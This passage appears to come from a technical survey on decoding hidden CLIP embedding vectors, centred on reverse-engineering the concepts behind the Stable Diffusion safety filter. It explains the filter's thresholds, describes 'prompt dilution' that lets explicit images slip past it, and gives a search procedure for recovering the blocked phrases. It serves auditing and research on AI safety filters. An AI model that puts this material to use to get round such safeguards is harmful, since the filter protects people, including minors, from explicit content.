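With fifteen attempts, the true blocking rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%, and the researchers do not say how many attempts they made with the other names. Changing the name also changes the picture that Stable Diffusion draws, so the images of Trump may have shown more bare skin than the others. Comparing ordinary photographs of all these people, fully dressed, with the "nsfw" vector would test whether bare skin explains the difference. Nobody has traced the source of the association, which could be web captions that mention Trump alongside such labels.

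The same association would mislead someone working in the opposite direction. If an outsider who did not know the phrase ranked a large photo collection by closeness to the hidden vector, pictures of a politician could appear near the top. The outsider might then accuse the developers of political censorship, although the developers had typed only "nsfw". Other harmless images could appear there too. Rando and colleagues mention abstract pictures, found by the artist Hannu Töyrylä, that matched one of the filter's special care concepts and were also close to "nude".

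### Opposites and negation

Words with opposite meanings tend to appear in the same kinds of sentence, and they often end up close together in a vector space. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) measured this closeness for 71 pairs of opposites in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, a paper on describing CLIP vectors as sums of word vectors. They also compared every word in a large vocabulary with the same word preceded by "not".

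| Comparison | Average cosine | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| A word and its opposite | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| A word and "not" plus the word | 0.87 | 0.61 |

Most single words in CLIP have high cosines with each other whatever they mean, so the high raw cosines between opposites are weak evidence that CLIP hardly separates them. Centring, which subtracts the average vector, removes the part that words share, and two random words then have a cosine of about 0. Opposites average 0.14 after centring, only slightly closer than random words, though the pairs vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.22. These cosines are far from −1, so an outsider cannot find a word's opposite by looking in the reverse direction.

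Negation is a more serious problem, because "not" plus a word stays close to the word even after centring. Photograph captions seldom mention what is absent, so training probably did little to teach CLIP what "not" does. Even the raw cosine between an image and its own caption is lower, on average, than the similarity between a word and its negation. A hidden vector for "not a dog" would probably have "dog" as one of its nearest words, and a candidate list of single words would contain no better description.

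Prefixes have a similar effect when the words are drawn as pictures. Gjølbye and colleagues tested 75 pairs of words. Forty paired a singular with its plural, and most of the other 35 paired a negated word with its base, such as "disappear" and "appear". CLIP put the partner among the ten nearest words for 74 of the 75 pairs, and SigLIP 2 did so for all of them. Much of this may be due to shared spelling, since the two words in each pair look alike.

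### Spelling and sound

Gjølbye and colleagues directly tested whether spelling affects closeness. For each of 150 words, they chose a synonym and a word that differs by one letter. For "torch", these were "flashlight" and "touch". If closeness followed meaning, the synonym would be nearer.

| Model | Lookalike among ten nearest | Synonym among ten nearest |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 128 of 150 | 30 of 150 |
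| SigLIP 2 | 142 of 150 | 9 of 150 |
| DINOv3-7B | 93 of 150 | 15 of 150 |

Words that are close in CLIP's space are sometimes similar in spelling rather than meaning. The nearest words to "Porsche" were "porch", "perch" and "epoch", and the nearest to "petrol" was "patrol". For "Germany", however, the nearest were "Berlin", "Austria" and "Poland". DINOv3-7B, an image model trained without captions, still found some synonyms and matched CLIP on capitals, apparently because it learned something about meaning from words that appear in photographs.

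These figures come from the image encoder, which processes a word as a picture. The text encoder receives tokens, and "porsche" and "porch" do not get similar initial embeddings merely because they share letters. An outsider who compares text vectors should therefore find fewer words that are close only because they look alike. The problem returns when the hidden vector comes from an image with writing in it, such as a poster or a screenshot.

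Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-Biased Image Classification*, measured how much words written on an image change CLIP's classification of it. They put 150 different words on each of 274 photographs, making 41,100 images. When the written word was one of the possible labels, CLIP changed its answer for 93% of images in tests with broad categories such as "animal", and for 74% in tests with narrower ones. It changed its answer just as readily when the word was unrelated to the picture, and similar spelling made no difference. The word nearest to a labelled jar's vector may therefore be the word on the label, whatever the jar contains.

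Sound has a much smaller effect. Matsuhira, Hirayama and colleagues (2023) point out in *IPA-CLIP* that CLIP's text encoder works from spelling, not pronunciation. People hearing the invented word "britch" might think of a bridge, but CLIP has no direct way to connect the two. To test this, the researchers replaced the first consonant of 216 object names, turning "desk" into "zesk", for example, and kept the 3,530 results that were not real words. They also trained a new encoder on phonetic symbols to give the same vectors as CLIP's text encoder, and it handled the invented words more phonetically than CLIP did. With the original CLIP, an outsider can mostly ignore words that only sound like the answer, unless they are also spelled like it.

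### Which words have trustworthy neighbours

CLIP learned from captions, so its neighbours should be most reliable for words that name something visible. The ratings support this, as CLIP's text vector scores 0.73 on the nouns of RG-65 and 0.13 on the verbs of SimVerb-3500. The size of the gap is uncertain because RG-65 is small and the two lists differ in more than part of speech. On HyperLex, the advantage is smaller, at 0.48 for nouns against 0.44 for all words.

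When Bhalla and colleagues describe images as combinations of words, nouns also appear more often and with larger weights than verbs and adjectives. The researchers suggest that a noun can already contain the information in an adjective, as "lemon" contains "yellow" and "fruit". A hidden vector near "lemon" might therefore stand for a colour rather than the fruit.

In several experiments, models capture concrete words, which name things people can perceive, better than abstract ones such as "justice". *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes* (2023) describes small CLIP-style models trained on images paired with either whole captions or single words from those captions. According to *Lexicon-Level Contrastive Visual-Grounding Improves Language Modeling* (2024), the models trained on images and single words captured concrete words in a more human-like way than less concrete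 ones, while language-only models did not show this difference. Models trained on whole captions, as CLIP is, were markedly less efficient at learning word meanings.

Chen's review of earlier work includes a similar result for models that mix text and images in one network. These models beat the text-only model BERT on word lists with many concrete words, including RG-65, but not on the more abstract WordSim-353 and SimLex-999. In another experiment in the review, CLIP was better than BERT at telling whether two captions described the same image, but did poorly on general text similarity.

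Using a new dataset of words at different levels of concreteness, Chen found that abstract words were not necessarily harder for CLIP-like encoders than for text-only models. Both kinds of model can still do worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, as an earlier study that Chen cites found for CLIP and BERT.

There is less evidence on word frequency. Training adjusts a word's position many times if the word appears in many captions, so its position should be more reliable than that of a rare word, which the encoder may have to build from fragments. Most of the tests above cannot confirm this because they use familiar words. Gjølbye and colleagues aimed for words that occur at least once per million words of text, and Amatuni and colleagues chose things that infants encounter daily. The scores from these tests probably overstate how well neighbours work for technical terms, slang and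 uncommon names.

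## How near a neighbour must be to count as evidence

Every vector, even a random one, has a nearest word in any word list. Finding that "yacht" is nearest to a hidden vector is therefore evidence of what the vector represents only if we know how high a cosine similarity a wrong word would reach. That baseline depends on the length of the word list, the encoder, and whether the hidden vector came from a text or an image.

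### What chance alone produces

Suppose the candidates are N directions drawn uniformly at random in d dimensions, independently of the hidden vector h. We can rotate the axes so that h lies along the first one without changing any cosine. The cosine between h and a candidate of length 1 is then the candidate's first entry. The squares of the candidate's d entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and a typical cosine is about 1/√d from 0. With d = 768, that is 0.036.

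In so many dimensions the cosines closely follow a bell curve, and the probability that one of them exceeds a value c is roughly exp(−dc²/2). Among N candidates, about N × exp(−dc²/2) exceed c. The largest cosine lies near the value of c at which this number falls to 1:

N × exp(−dc²/2) = 1, which gives c = √(2 ln N / d)

For 10,000 candidates and 768 dimensions, this is √(18.42 / 768), or 0.155. The formula slightly overestimates the largest of 10,000 such cosines, which averages about 0.14.

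| Candidates | Chance level, d = 768 | Chance level, d = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| 1 million | 0.190 | 0.232 |
| 1 trillion | 0.268 | 0.329 |

A longer list raises the chance level slowly, because that level depends only on the logarithm of the list's length, N. If real words behaved like random directions, a cosine of 0.5 would be overwhelming evidence for any list a computer could process.

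### Why unrelated words score far higher

Unlike random directions, the vectors for unrelated words can have a high cosine similarity. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (Goodge, Hooi and Ng, 2024) compares the ten category names of a standard photograph collection, such as "airplane" and "cat", with 1,850 other object names, each placed in the sentence "This is a photo of a …". Almost all the pairs were unrelated, yet the average cosine in the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP was around 0.75. The repeated sentence probably accounts for part of that similarity.

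A simple model explains such scores by a component that all text vectors share. Each text vector of length 1 is written as

t = √b · u + √(1 − b) · r

where u is the shared direction, r is a direction at a right angle to u that holds whatever is particular to the text, and b is a number between 0 and 1. The cosine between two texts is then

cos(t₁, t₂) = b + (1 − b)(r₁ · r₂)

For unrelated texts r₁ · r₂ is close to 0, so their cosine is close to b, the baseline. Solving for the part that depends on the particular texts gives

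residual similarity = (cos − b) / (1 − b)

With an assumed baseline cosine of 0.7, a cosine of 0.93 leaves a residual similarity of (0.93 − 0.7) / 0.3, or about 0.77. Removing the baseline increases the angle between the vectors from 22 degrees to 40. A cosine of 0.75 leaves a residual similarity of only 0.17, about what the best of 10,000 random directions would reach.

The averages that Bhalla and colleagues measured before and after centring let us check the assumed baseline of 0.7. The formula gives a baseline of about 0.67 both for opposites (0.72 before, 0.14 after) and for negations (0.87 before, 0.61 after).

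The model treats b as the same for all texts, which is only roughly true. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (2024) reports each vector's average cosine with all the others in MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. An estimate that used only the collection's average vector had a correlation of 0.9998 with these figures. The fit is close because the average of h · t over many vectors t equals the dot product of h with their average. An outsider can therefore find a hidden vector's own baseline by taking a single dot product with the average vector.

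Baselines also vary between kinds of text. For MS-COCO captions and images, Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine of only about 0.3 within each modality. In *Diversity and Diffusion*, Marwood, Baluja and Alon (2023) compared short prompts for 1,000 kinds of object with elaborate prompts that added words such as "beautiful" and "extremely small". In a CLIP model with 768-number vectors, the average cosine between short and elaborate prompts for the same object was 0.70. That is lower than mostly unrelated labels scored in the test by Goodge and colleagues, although the models differed. The short prompt nearest to an elaborate one still named the right object 98.8% of the time.

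Even within a single model, the same cosine can mean different things in different regions of the space. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) describes that space as a mixture of clusters with unequal density. A hidden vector in a dense region may have many words at a cosine of 0.9 or higher, while one in a sparse region may have none.

A fixed cosine threshold is unreliable across text-only encoders. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, tested six of them on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, but a threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at least that similar. Tacheny then fitted a rising curve for each encoder to convert its cosines into human ratings. Such a curve changes what the nearest word's score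 means but not which word is nearest. Of the pairs accepted at 0.8, the share that people also rated as similar ranged from 29.0% to 73.4% across encoders before the conversion, and from 78.9% to 85.9% after it.

### The modality gap

Cosines between images and texts are on a much lower scale. In the experiment by Goodge and colleagues, photographs had a cosine of around 0.25 with their own category names, a third of what mostly unrelated names had with each other. The cause is the modality gap, which Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, measure with a gap vector:

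g = average image vector − average text vector

The squared length of g gives the size of the gap. Marwood and colleagues found that a flat boundary separated all their prompt vectors from all their image vectors.

The gap explains why the Stable Diffusion filter's thresholds are low. Rando and colleagues list 0.18 for "sexual", 0.19 for nine of the 17 blocked concepts, 0.21 for five others, and 0.20 and 0.22 for the remaining two. The filter therefore blacks out an image with a cosine of 0.23 to any of these vectors. By comparison, the near matches among words all scored above 0.9, and a word with a cosine of 0.7 may be unrelated to the concept.

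The filter's thresholds lie just below the score of a typical correct match. Marwood and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.24 between Stable Diffusion's images and their prompts. An image that shows much besides the blocked concept scores lower and can pass the filter. Rando and colleagues call this prompt dilution. When they asked for a street scene with a billboard showing explicit content, the filter missed about half of the resulting images.

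Images also differ in how close they lie to text in general. Goodge and colleagues used similarity to a category name to decide whether an image belonged to that category. Images close to the whole list of object names tended to be wrongly accepted, and images far from the list tended to be wrongly rejected. A filter with fixed thresholds can probably make the same errors.

Researchers disagree about why the gap exists, and Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) review the explanations in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. Some researchers think that two randomly initialised encoders start with their outputs in separate narrow cones, and that training never brings the cones together. Others blame the training objective, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes the rest apart, and can settle into a compromise that leaves the modalities separate.

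Mager and colleagues tested the first explanation by removing every difference between the encoders. They gave two small image encoders the same starting weights and trained them on differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits. The two sets of vectors coincided at the start but separated immediately at a temperature of 0.01, the value CLIP's temperature reaches in training. The objective can therefore create a gap by itself, at least in a small model. CLIP's loss compares images only with captions, so moving all the captions away from all the images lowers the scores of wrong pairs, and the loss doesn't penalize the separation itself.

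Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, used a sparse autoencoder on trained models and found directions that are active only for images or only for texts. A few strong ones act as a constant offset for their modality. Removing the single-modality directions closed the gap between image and text embeddings without harming performance. This account describes what the gap consists of, so it is compatible with the gap originating in the training objective.

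The gap between image and text vectors distorts the size of a cosine much more than the order of the candidates. If every text vector contains the same offset δ, then h · (t + δ) = h · t + h · δ, where h · δ is the same for every word. Grassucci, Cicchetti and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* by training models with smaller gaps. These models were hardly any different at finding the right caption, but they were better at grouping images and texts by subject, which depends on absolute distances. For a hidden vector that came from an image, the right word may therefore rank first with a cosine of only 0.25.

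### Hubs

A word can also rank first because its vector is a hub, meaning that it appears among the nearest neighbours of very many others. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, trace hubs to neural networks crowding their vectors into a narrow part of the space. A vector near the middle of that crowd is generally closer to the others than they are to each other, so it ranks first in many searches without being a good match for any of them.

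In *NeighborRetr*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for hubs in CLIP by counting how often each image in a set appeared among the 15 nearest to a text query. A few images appeared extremely often, and these hubs were largely irrelevant to the queries that returned them. Many other images almost never appeared.

A hub word, one that appears among the neighbours of many encodings, may top the list for several unrelated hidden vectors, falsely suggesting that they share a theme. The right word may also be one that seldom ranks high for any vector. An outsider can identify the hubs before the search begins by counting how often each candidate appears among the neighbours of a few thousand other encodings.

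### What the corrections change

Centring removes the shared component. The outsider averages the vectors of a large and varied word list, subtracts the average from the hidden vector and from every candidate, and rescales the results to length 1. If the hidden vector came from an image, the outsider subtracts the average of many image vectors from it instead. In MS-COCO, centring lowered the average cosine within each modality from about 0.3 to 0, and the average cosine between images and texts was also 0 afterwards.

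Centred cosines are easier to read, but centring does not always improve the ranking. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) subtract the average vector of a large word set from a word's vector before using it to search for images, and warn that with some models this step is unnecessary or adds noise. Sato and colleagues tested centring on ten sets of images by having CLIP pick the nearest category name for each image. Centring lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points on a set of flower images and raised it by 4.1 on a set of satellite photographs.

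Closing the gap by shifting the vectors is riskier. Sato and colleagues subtracted αg from each image vector and added αg to each text vector. At α = 0.5 the two averages coincide, but accuracy was 15.1 points lower on average than with no shift. For a given image, the shift adds −α(g · t) to the score of category name t, plus a term that is the same for all names. Some names gain more than others and become hubs. In the worst setting for each image set, 67% of the answers that changed from right to wrong went to the five most common wrong names. ViT-L/14, the filter's encoder, lost 10.5 points.

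A smaller gap therefore does not necessarily mean better predictions. One of the trained corrections that Sato and colleagues examined shrank the gap while maintaining or improving accuracy, but it required retraining the model, which an outsider with a hidden vector from the original model cannot do.

Hub-aware scaling lowers the score of words that are close to everything. The version that Sato and colleagues used, cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), computes

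CSLS(h, t) = 2 cos(h, t) − r(h) − r(t)

where r(h) is the average cosine between h and its ten nearest candidates, and r(t) is the average cosine between t and its ten nearest vectors in a set of reference queries. Suppose that "thing" has a cosine of 0.80 with the hidden vector and an r(t) of 0.82, while "yacht" has 0.79 and 0.74. The term r(h) is the same for both, so it can be ignored. "Thing" gets 1.60 − 0.82 = 0.78 and "yacht" gets 1.58 − 0.74 = 0.84, which puts "yacht" first. With CSLS, the loss from closing the gap shrank from 15.1 points to 7.4.

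Another method, the inverted softmax, divides exp(cos(h, t)/τ) by the sum of the same expression over all the reference queries, which lowers the score of a word that is close to many of them. Pan and colleagues showed that this evens out how often each candidate ranks first, but that it can make results worse when the reference queries differ too much from the candidates. Someone with only the filter's 20 vectors would need to encode a few thousand similar phrases as reference queries.

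The last correction removes dimensions. In *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise*, Grzywaczewski, Płudowski and Biecek (2026) ranked directions by how much a model's vectors vary along them. The variation drops sharply after a certain point, and they treat the directions past it as noise. They counted 164 such directions out of 768 in ViT-L/14, and 405 out of 1,024 in the largest SigLIP 2 model they tested. The images with the largest components in these directions were mostly placeholders for pictures that were no longer available.

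The table compares the corrections. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct name is among the five nearest.

| Correction | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | Average cosine within a modality | about 0.3 | about 0 |
| Centring | Accuracy on ten image sets | baseline | −4.2 to +4.1 points |
| Shifting the averages together | Mean accuracy on ten image sets | baseline | −15.1 points |
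| The same shift, with CSLS | Mean accuracy on ten image sets | baseline | −7.4 points |
| Removing 164 noise dimensions | Top-5 accuracy, ViT-L/14 | 91.2% | 91.1% |
| Removing 164 random dimensions | Top-5 accuracy, ViT-L/14 | 91.2% | 89.3% |

Removing the noise dimensions does no harm but helps a word search little. In ViT-L/14, it raised the cosine between images and their captions by only about 0.001. It matters more for the chance formula, because using 604 useful dimensions instead of 768 raises the chance level for 10,000 candidates from 0.155 to 0.175. The true figure is higher still, since the remaining dimensions do not vary equally. *IsoCLIP* (2026) removes more, keeping only a middle band of directions that CLIP's final matrices treat about equally. This improved searches for images with other images. CLIP is not trained to compare images with each other, or words with each other.

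### A test for a near match

An exact match needs no baseline. To judge a near match, the outsider can run the same search on vectors that have a known meaning or none, and compare their top scores with the near match's score.

The first control is a set of random directions, whose top score should be about 0.14 on a list of 10,000 words. A hidden vector that scores no higher probably comes from another encoder or is not in the shared space. A stricter control adds a random direction to the average text vector, in the proportions of the model above. With a baseline of 0.7, its top score should be about 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.155, or 0.75. A hidden vector that scores near this level resembles text in general rather than any particular word.

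The most useful control is a set of real phrases unrelated to the suspected answer. The outsider encodes several hundred of them, removes their exact wording from the candidate list and records the top score for each. These are the scores to expect when the right answer is missing. A person can also judge whether each nearest word describes its phrase correctly. Plotting how often it does at each score gives a conversion curve like Tacheny's for this encoder and list. The same run shows whether the winning word is a hub, because a hub will also score high with many of the unrelated phrases.

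Counting standard deviations above the list's average is quicker but needs a strict cut-off. Tokas and colleagues count an image patch as showing a concept if its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average, which selects about 7% of patches. On a list of 10,000 words, the same cut-off would accept nearly 700. If the scores were random draws from a bell curve, the highest of 10,000 would lie about 3.9 standard deviations above the average.

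The margin over the runner-up is a separate check. Here is a set of results with invented scores, apart from the first two rows, which follow from the calculations above:

| Vector | Top score | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Average text vector plus random direction | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Known phrases, wording removed (average) | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Hidden vector A | 0.93 | 0.87 |
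| Hidden vector B | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Vector A stands out on both counts. With a baseline of 0.7, its margin of 0.06 corresponds to 0.20 in residual similarity. Vector B scores like any phrase missing from the list, and its top two words are tied. A tie between "boat" and "ship" would still suggest a subject, but a tie between "boat" and "lemon" would mean the search had found nothing. Plurals and spelling variants of the top word should not count as runners-up, since they would shrink the margin without offering a different meaning.

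A guess can score high and still differ from the hidden phrase in an important way. Of the three near matches in the Stable Diffusion filter, the guess that scored 0.95 lacked only an adjective, and the one that scored 0.94 had "small" where the developers had written "little". The one that scored 0.93 referred to a person in general, but the hidden phrase referred to a child.

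## Phrases built from several words

Seven of the 20 texts behind the Stable Diffusion filter's vectors were two-word phrases. Rando and colleagues recovered all 13 single-word texts exactly, but only four of the seven phrases. A list of single words cannot contain a phrase, but it often contains the words in the phrase, because their vectors tend to lie close to the phrase's vector. An outsider can combine those words into a guess and run it through the encoder.

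### The additive model

The simplest account of a phrase's vector is that it points in the same direction as the sum of its component words' vectors. Let a and b be the vectors of two words, each of length 1, with a cosine of c between them. Their sum has length √(2 + 2c), so its cosine with either word is

cos(a, a + b) = (1 + c) / √(2 + 2c) = √((1 + c) / 2)

For c = 0.6, this is 0.89. An unrelated word that has a cosine of 0.6 with both a and b has a cosine of only 0.67 with their sum. By the chance formula from the previous section, the highest cosine among 10,000 unrelated words would be about 0.72, so both component words should stand out.

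For a phrase of n words that all have a cosine of c with each other, the cosine between the sum and each word is √((1 + (n − 1)c) / n). With c = 0.6, longer phrases give these values:

| Words in the phrase | Cosine with a component word | Cosine with an unrelated word |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The gap shrinks from 0.22 to 0.10, so component words become harder to pick out as a phrase gets longer.

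Real phrases follow the model only roughly. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested the model on 5,000 pairs of words such as "bird" and "swamp". They encoded "a photo of a bird", "a photo of a swamp" and "a photo of a bird, swamp", and compared the third vector with the sum of the first two. For Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, and for the language model BERT, they used the words alone. The last column below follows from the other two, since the phrase's average cosine with its two words equals √((1 + c) / 2) times its cosine with their sum.

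| Model | Between the two words | Phrase and sum | Phrase and each word |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Word2Vec | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

In ViT-L/14, the filter's encoder, the cosine between a pair of words and either word in it is about 0.14 higher than the cosine between the two words themselves. In the larger SigLIP 2 model the difference is only 0.05, so the right words could easily be hard to tell from others. The repeated "a photo of a" raises all the cosines for CLIP and SigLIP 2, and two nouns joined by a comma are not quite an ordinary phrase.

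Bhalla and colleagues ran a similar check on whole captions. They joined two captions end to end and looked for the weighted sum of the separate captions' vectors that came closest to the joined caption's vector. The best weights averaged 0.59 for the first caption and 0.47 for the second, and the sum had a cosine similarity of 0.88 with the joined caption's vector. When they did the same with pairs of pictures placed in opposite corners of a blank image, the cosine similarity was about 0.76.

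Addition works because of how CLIP turns dot products into probabilities. The logarithm of the probability that a text and an image belong together is their dot product plus a constant. If the vector for "red car" is the sum of a "red" part and a "car" part, their dot products with the image add, so the probabilities multiply. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) prove in *Linear Spaces of Meanings* that the vectors for a set of phrases split exactly into such parts if and only if the parts are conditionally independent given any image. This means that how well "red" fits a given image must not depend on whether the noun is "car" or "house", which is roughly true of many colours and objects.

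Trager and colleagues compute better vectors to add, which they call ideal words, by averaging over phrases instead of encoding each word alone. With three colours and two objects, for example, the ideal word for "green" is the average of the vectors for "a green bike" and "a green house", minus the average for all six phrases.

One test of ideal words used ViT-L/14 on photographs labelled with an attribute and an object. On MIT-States, which has 28,175 possible pairs of labels, encoding every pair as a phrase gave the right pair for 7.7% of images. Adding the vectors of separately encoded words gave 10.0%, and adding ideal words gave 11.5% with only 360 vectors. On a collection of shoe photographs, whole phrases did best at 12.4%, followed by ideal words at 10.8% and separately encoded words at 8.4%. Accuracy was low in every case, but the results show that a sum can replace the encoded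 phrase with little loss.

This greatly reduces the work of searching pairs of words. Apart from rescaling to length 1, the hidden vector's dot product with a sum of vectors is the sum of its dot products with each one. Ranking the first words and the second words separately therefore ranks all their combinations, so the outsider has to encode only the most promising pairs.

### Suggesting and confirming a phrase

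Rando and colleagues did this by hand. They looked through the ten single words nearest to each unsolved vector for words that would make sense together, and so arrived at "explicit content" from "explicit" and "content".

The same procedure can run automatically:

```
words = the ten single words nearest to the hidden vector
guesses = every ordered pair of these words           (90 phrases)

repeat:
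    encode the guesses and compute their cosines
    if one exceeds 0.9999:
        report it as the exact match and stop
    if none beats the best phrase so far:
        report that phrase as a near match and stop
    best = the guess with the highest cosine
    guesses = best with one word replaced by, or
              with one word added from, the full list
```

At 10,000 texts a minute, the first round takes about half a second. Replacing one word of a two-word phrase with every word on a list of 10,000 takes about a minute, while testing all 100 million pairs would take about a week.

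After each wrong guess, the outsider can also see whether the search is getting closer by checking whether the cosine rose or fell. The search can still get stuck on a phrase that no single change improves, so an outsider may want to restart it from several of the ten words.

The procedure needs care in cases like the three near matches from the previous section. One round of replacements would probably have turned "small girl" into "little girl", because "little" is on any list of common English words.

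Under the additive model, one word from a two-word phrase should score about 0.89 if both words count equally. The guess that lacked an adjective scored 0.95, which suggests that the adjective contributed only about half as much as the noun, and such a word is easy to miss. The guess was also the exact match for another of the filter's vectors, so it could not be the hidden text for this one. Trying every word in the list in front of the noun would have taken about a minute.

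One guess missed that the phrase concerned a minor. This was by far the most important of the three errors, yet the guess scored 0.93, only 0.01 to 0.02 below the others.

### Sparse sums of concepts

Combining words by hand becomes slow when a vector contains many concepts, as an image's vector does. Bhalla and colleagues developed a systematic method, SpLiCE (Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings), which describes a vector as a weighted sum of a few concepts from a fixed dictionary.

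The dictionary contains 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word expressions, drawn from the most frequent in the captions of LAION-400M, a large collection of web images. Explicit captions were removed first, and the list was pruned so that no two concepts had a cosine similarity above 0.9. A two-word expression was also dropped if its vector had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average of its words' vectors, because the words alone already covered it. Someone auditing a filter against explicit images would have to put the explicit words back.

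Let C be a table whose columns are the dictionary's vectors, z the vector to explain, and w a list of 15,000 weights, one for each concept. All the vectors are centred and have length 1. Ideally, the program would find

the smallest number of non-zero weights such that cos(z, Cw) ≥ 1 − ε, with no negative weights

where ε is a small tolerance. Checking every combination of concepts would take far too long, so Bhalla and colleagues solve an easier problem:

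minimise ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>, with every w<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0

The first term is the squared distance between the weighted sum and the vector. The second penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly 0. A larger λ gives a shorter list of concepts.

In an invented example with three numbers per vector, the hidden vector is z = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the dictionary has three words.

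| Word | Vector | Cosine with z | Weight at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| automobile | (0.9, 0, 0.44) | 0.72 | 0 |
| red | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.4 |

A ranking by cosine puts "automobile" second, although the word adds almost nothing once "car" is on the list. The sum leaves it out and keeps "red", which accounts for the part of z that "car" cannot. The difference matters more with a long dictionary, because synonyms and plurals of one component word can fill all ten places in a ranking. If λ is 0.6 or more, the sum drops "red" too, so an outsider should try several values of λ.

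Negative weights are banned because a negative weight on "tiger" would have no clear meaning, and opposites such as "day" and "night" do not point in opposite directions in CLIP's space. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the fit improved slightly, but the concepts matched people's captions less well because many were not in the picture.

"Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)" tested the method on a ViT-B/32 model trained on LAION data by replacing each image's vector with a sum of 20 to 35 concept vectors and then classifying the image as usual.

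| Image collection | Accuracy, original vector | Accuracy, sum of concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 | 96% | 96% |
| VOC 2007 | 92% | 83% |

The sums preserved most of the information needed for classification. They did worse on ImageNet, a large collection with many animal species, because names such as "red-breasted merganser" are hard to build from one- and two-word concepts. Adding ImageNet's category names to the dictionary improved the results considerably.

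However, the sums had low cosines with the original vectors, often no higher than those of sums built from random directions. Bhalla and colleagues think this is because CLIP's vectors also contain information unrelated to meaning. Because the cosines are low, an outsider cannot confirm a SpLiCE description by comparing its sum with the hidden vector. If the hidden vector encodes a phrase, the outsider still has to combine the suggested concepts into a phrase and run the encoder on it.

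Other evidence also suggests that the concepts describe what the vectors contain. In a user study with 20 images, people rated SpLiCE's top six concepts as more relevant to the image and more informative than those of two earlier methods. Bhalla and colleagues also set the weights for glasses to 0 in the vectors of celebrity photographs. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%.

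Some concepts describe things associated with an object rather than the object itself. "Lilac flowers" was a common concept for ImageNet's monarch butterflies, and nearly half of the validation images of monarchs showed purple flowers. "Doll" was the seventh most common concept for kimonos, although every picture showed a real person. Someone who had only the vectors could not tell that the flowers were in many of the images but the dolls were not.

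### Compounds whose meaning is not in their parts

The additive model assumes that a word contributes the same thing whatever words are next to it. Trager and colleagues show that this fails for "green house". When they gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" changed the meaning of "green" in the images. When they replaced the prompt's encoding with a sum of ideal words, computed from five colours and four objects, "green" meant the colour. The phrase's encoding therefore differs from the sum of its parts in a way that changes the image. Someone who didn't know the phrase and tried to decode its encoding might find words about plants nearby and never think of a colour.

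Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, measured how well addition works for compounds in text-only models. For 8,956 English compounds, from "bookstore" to "hamstring", they compared the compound's vector with the sum of its two words' vectors. They also fitted a ridge regression, which uses learned weights to predict the compound's vector from those of the two words.

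| Model | Cosine, simple addition | Cosine, ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| BERT | 0.89 | 0.93 |

Of the four models, BERT had the highest cosine between a compound's vector and the sum of its two words' vectors, but it is the worst at representing compounds as sums. Its vectors for random pairs of compounds are also very similar, so a high cosine is weak evidence that the sum represents the compound. In the other three models, the cosines for sums were clearly higher than those for random pairs. Multiplying the two words' vectors entry by entry, instead of adding them, gave cosines near 0 in those three models.

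Nagar and colleagues also made up 10,000 compounds, such as "zoodough". In Mistral's model, the average cosine for these was 0.86, about the same as for real compounds. A model has no established meaning for "zoodough", so it naturally represents the word as a sum of its parts. The similar average suggests that most real compounds behave like sums too, but it can hide exceptions such as "hamstring", whose meaning isn't clear from its parts.

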